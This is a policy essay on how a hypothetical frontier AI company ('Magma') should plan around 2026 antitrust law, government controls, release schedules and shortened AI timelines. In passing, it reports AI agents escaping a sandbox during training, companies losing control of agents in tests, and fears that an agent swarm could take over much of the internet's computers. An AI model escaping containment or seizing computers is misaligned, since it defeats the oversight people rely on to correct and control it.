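Washington has shown little interest in an antitrust waiver for AI, although some senators tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption from competition law (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid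 'Moat-Digging'*).

Antitrust experts are less hostile to cooperation than these remarks suggest. In November, a group of them were asked about a coordinated slowdown for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. These positions are compatible for most purposes, because clear guidance could protect security work without permitting a joint slowdown.

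The government could provide some protection from antitrust law now. The Justice Department can review a proposed arrangement and say whether it intends to bring a challenge. The department and the Federal Trade Commission have also been revising their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The last version dates from 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Defense Production Act goes further. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, but the president would have to want such an agreement.

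Trump has sponsored one joint commitment. On 29 September, 11 days after the lawsuit, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". The accord covers how each company supervises itself and does not address how fast it moves, so it is fairly safe from an antitrust claim but does little to stop a race.

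The recommendation therefore needs amending. Magma should share safety methods and security warnings under written rules, with competition lawyers present. It can announce its own waiting period, but shouldn't make that period depend on a competitor's answer. If it wants a joint slowdown, it should ask for a law that binds everyone. A merger with a leading competitor would need approval from the same officials who suspect the companies of trying to keep competitors out.

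### Protective deployment

Karnofsky expected governments to be partners in deploying defensive AI, but Magma would choose its customers.

Governments are most clearly involved in this part of the plan. Under Trump's order of June 2026, a developer and the government choose the first trusted partners together. Officials had already objected to wider access to Mythos, and they later vetted the first customers for GPT-5.6. A developer can legally refuse all this, but refusing would be very risky after what happened to Fable 5.

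Government involvement may improve choices about who gets access. Magma knows which companies buy software, while officials know more about which water plants or hospitals foreign hackers are targeting. But officials may favour companies they like, and they can cut off defenders along with everyone else. When Anthropic shut down Mythos 5 on 12 June, organisations that used it to repair their systems lost access for two weeks.

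Magma should plan for that kind of interruption. It could keep an older model available and give partners finished repairs wherever possible, so that they don't depend on a model that may become unavailable. It also needs someone with authority to decide whether to submit a model for government review. Goryachev (2026) points out in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that the framework creates this work, although there is no job title for it yet.

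### Knowing officials before a crisis

Karnofsky advised companies to build relationships with governments well before they needed help, and to learn whom they could approach. He feared that a badly handled warning would only persuade officials to deploy the most advanced AI before their rivals did. As he predicted, much of Washington thought about AI in terms of beating rivals in 2025.

Anthropic had better government contacts than most AI companies, and American scientists had been testing its models since 2024, but it still received the Commerce Department's letter. Its contacts were with technical staff, while political appointees made the decision during a bitter dispute over a Pentagon contract. Talks with senior officials did help afterwards, and the department lifted the controls after 18 days.

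The old advice is too narrow for a government that changes this often. The American testing centre changed its name twice in less than two years, and two directors left in 2026. A company that relied on one trusted official would have had to start again several times. Magma should deal with Congress, the states and foreign institutes as well as the White House, and put agreements in writing so that they still hold after the people who made them leave.

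A company's credibility matters most for Karnofsky's last resort, in which Magma, his hypothetical AI company, urges governments to suppress dangerous AI projects, by force if necessary. Officials would have to believe a company that stands to gain if they stop its competitors. Magma would be more credible if it had published its own bad test results for years and accepted rules that hurt its business.

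### Magma holds a finished model for six months

The changes are easier to see in a single decision. Take the Magma that earns $2 billion a year and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The model finishes training on 1 December 2026. It is very good at hacking, and Magma isn't sure that it can trust it, so the company decides to hold it for six months. In 2022 Magma could have done this without telling anybody. Under the rules and practices of December 2026, the schedule might look like this:

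| Date | Event | Required or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Before training ends | Magma notifies the European Commission, if it plans to sell the model in Europe | Required |
| Around 1 March and 1 June | Magma sends California summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Required |
| 1 April | Federal testers get access, if the model passes the NSA's threshold | Voluntary |
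| 1 May | Trusted partners get the model; California's public report is probably due | Partner programme voluntary, report required |
| 1 June | Magma releases the model to everyone, with its European documents ready | Documents required |

No law forces Magma to delay releasing the model or to release it quickly. Magma has to tell more people about the risks, but for the first four months no federal scientist needs to see the model, and Magma's engineers may use it for almost anything. If Magma spent the six months before release having the model build its successor, the delay could make things worse, even though the release date alone would make Magma look very cautious.

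Three things could disrupt the schedule. First, a competitor might release a similar model in February. In 2022, Magma would have called the competitor and proposed that both companies wait, but its lawyers would now warn against the call. Second, the Commerce Department might send a letter restricting foreign access. If 12 of Magma's 40 alignment researchers were foreign nationals without permanent residence, Magma would lose 30 percent of the team while the model kept running. Third, military and intelligence agencies might want to use the model. They could not easily order Magma to hand it over, but Magma would find it hard to refuse if it hoped for government contracts.

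A better plan would start with the internal risk. Magma could forbid the model to work on its successor for 90 days, until 1 March, and bring in embedded evaluators in December. The 30-day window applies only to the White House framework, so Magma could ask CAISSI to test the model in January. It could also divide the alignment work so that no essential part depended entirely on foreign staff. None of these steps needs a new law. By April, when federal testers arrived under the framework, Magma would already know most of what they were likely to find and have two months left to fix it.

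The hold is still Magma's decision, but Magma does not control when it ends, at least for foreign users, because the Commerce Department could restrict the model on 2 June.

### Later plans give governments a larger part

Several planners have tried to add the missing government role to their plans. Karnofsky himself moved in this direction in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which proposes that a company or regulator decide in advance which protections must be in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability. Development or release would have to wait until they are. Companies could begin voluntarily, and governments could later make the commitments binding.

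*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives governments a much larger role. Governments would build the legal and technical means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, which Barnett and Scher call an "off switch", and then agree to halt frontier development. Barnett and Scher also consider a project run by the US government, light regulation, and countries deterring each other by threatening sabotage. In the scenario they favour, governments would stop all frontier developers, so Magma's months of careful private testing would hardly matter.

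*AI 2040: Plan A*, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes a plan in which countries agree to slow frontier AI before the United States regulates it seriously at home. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, suggests that starting with US regulation may be better. It proposes controlling when developers may build AI above a given level of ability.

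The obvious objection to an American slowdown is that China would catch up. Lifland and colleagues reply that China would slow down too, because its companies would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. This must be partly true, but how much China would slow down depends on how much of its progress comes from copying. If Chinese developers can make the same discoveries themselves, they would narrow the gap. Lifland and colleagues call their proposals tentative and wrote them in about a week.

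*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a different division of work, in which companies can accept evaluators and short waiting periods immediately, while governments pass rules that cover everyone and negotiate with China. This is the most useful of the plans for a company, because the company can carry out part of it even if the government does nothing. It is also the most convenient for Anthropic, which would keep building frontier models throughout.

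### Should companies rely on an erratic government?

Companies have good reasons to plan without the state. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty on his first day, then wanted early access to models 16 months later. In September 2026 he rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", but in November he agreed with Xi Jinping that some guardrails were needed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest proposals have been received coldly outside his company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to greet another tree. A safety plan that depends on Congress could easily come too late.

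Critics reply that the alternative is to trust the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but asks why the head of the leading company should set the pace. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and discuss how to structure safety talks until better leadership arrives in Washington. The companies' record supports some of this distrust. Several have weakened their promises to pause, and Fortune reported that in late September OpenAI said it was pausing training for a second time because its agents had escaped a sandbox again.

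Karnofsky's own argument also makes it hard to leave governments out. When a reader urged him in 2023 to tell AI companies to shut down, he answered that slowing the cautious companies without slowing the others could be worse than doing nothing. A long voluntary delay has the same problem, unless the cautious companies are so far ahead that the others don't matter. Only governments can make an unwilling company wait.

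The two sides are partly answering different questions. A company should not count on the government to restrain its competitors next year, because no federal law does so and the current administration may not want one. But it should expect that officials can restrict its own model at short notice. Magma therefore needs a plan that is safe without government help and still works if the government interferes. It should also push for a law, even a fairly burdensome one, since clear rules would reduce uncertainty and bind its less careful competitors.

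### Is this Magma's final year?

Karnofsky's scenario begins when Magma's leaders have good reason to think that they can build transformative AI within about a year. That may now be true of some real companies. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors now also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

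AI like that would almost certainly count as transformative. The forecasts rest mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so an error in that estimate would affect them all. The group has also just moved its dates by years, and could move them back. But people inside the companies describe something similar. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet's computers.

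The rest of the world also looks fairly familiar, as Karnofsky assumed. Economic growth is far below 30 percent a year, and researchers still cannot reliably determine a model's goals by examining its internals.

Magma's long lead is the assumption that fits 2026 least well. That year OpenAI's GPT-5.6 roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos at hacking within months, and by some estimates Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. A real company in Magma's position may therefore have less than half the shortest lead Karnofsky assumed. Lifland and Siegmann had warned that the lead might be this short.

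Karnofsky also expected the real transition to be more gradual than his scenario, and he seems to have been right. AI is already speeding up research, companies are losing control of agents in tests, and governments have begun to intervene, although nobody has announced a transformative system. It may therefore be unclear when Magma's final year begins.

The timing makes Congress's pace a serious problem. If the FRONTIER Act became law in July 2027, large developers would have until July 2028 to publish their federal safety frameworks. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI would by then probably have been doing the work of the best AI researchers for months.
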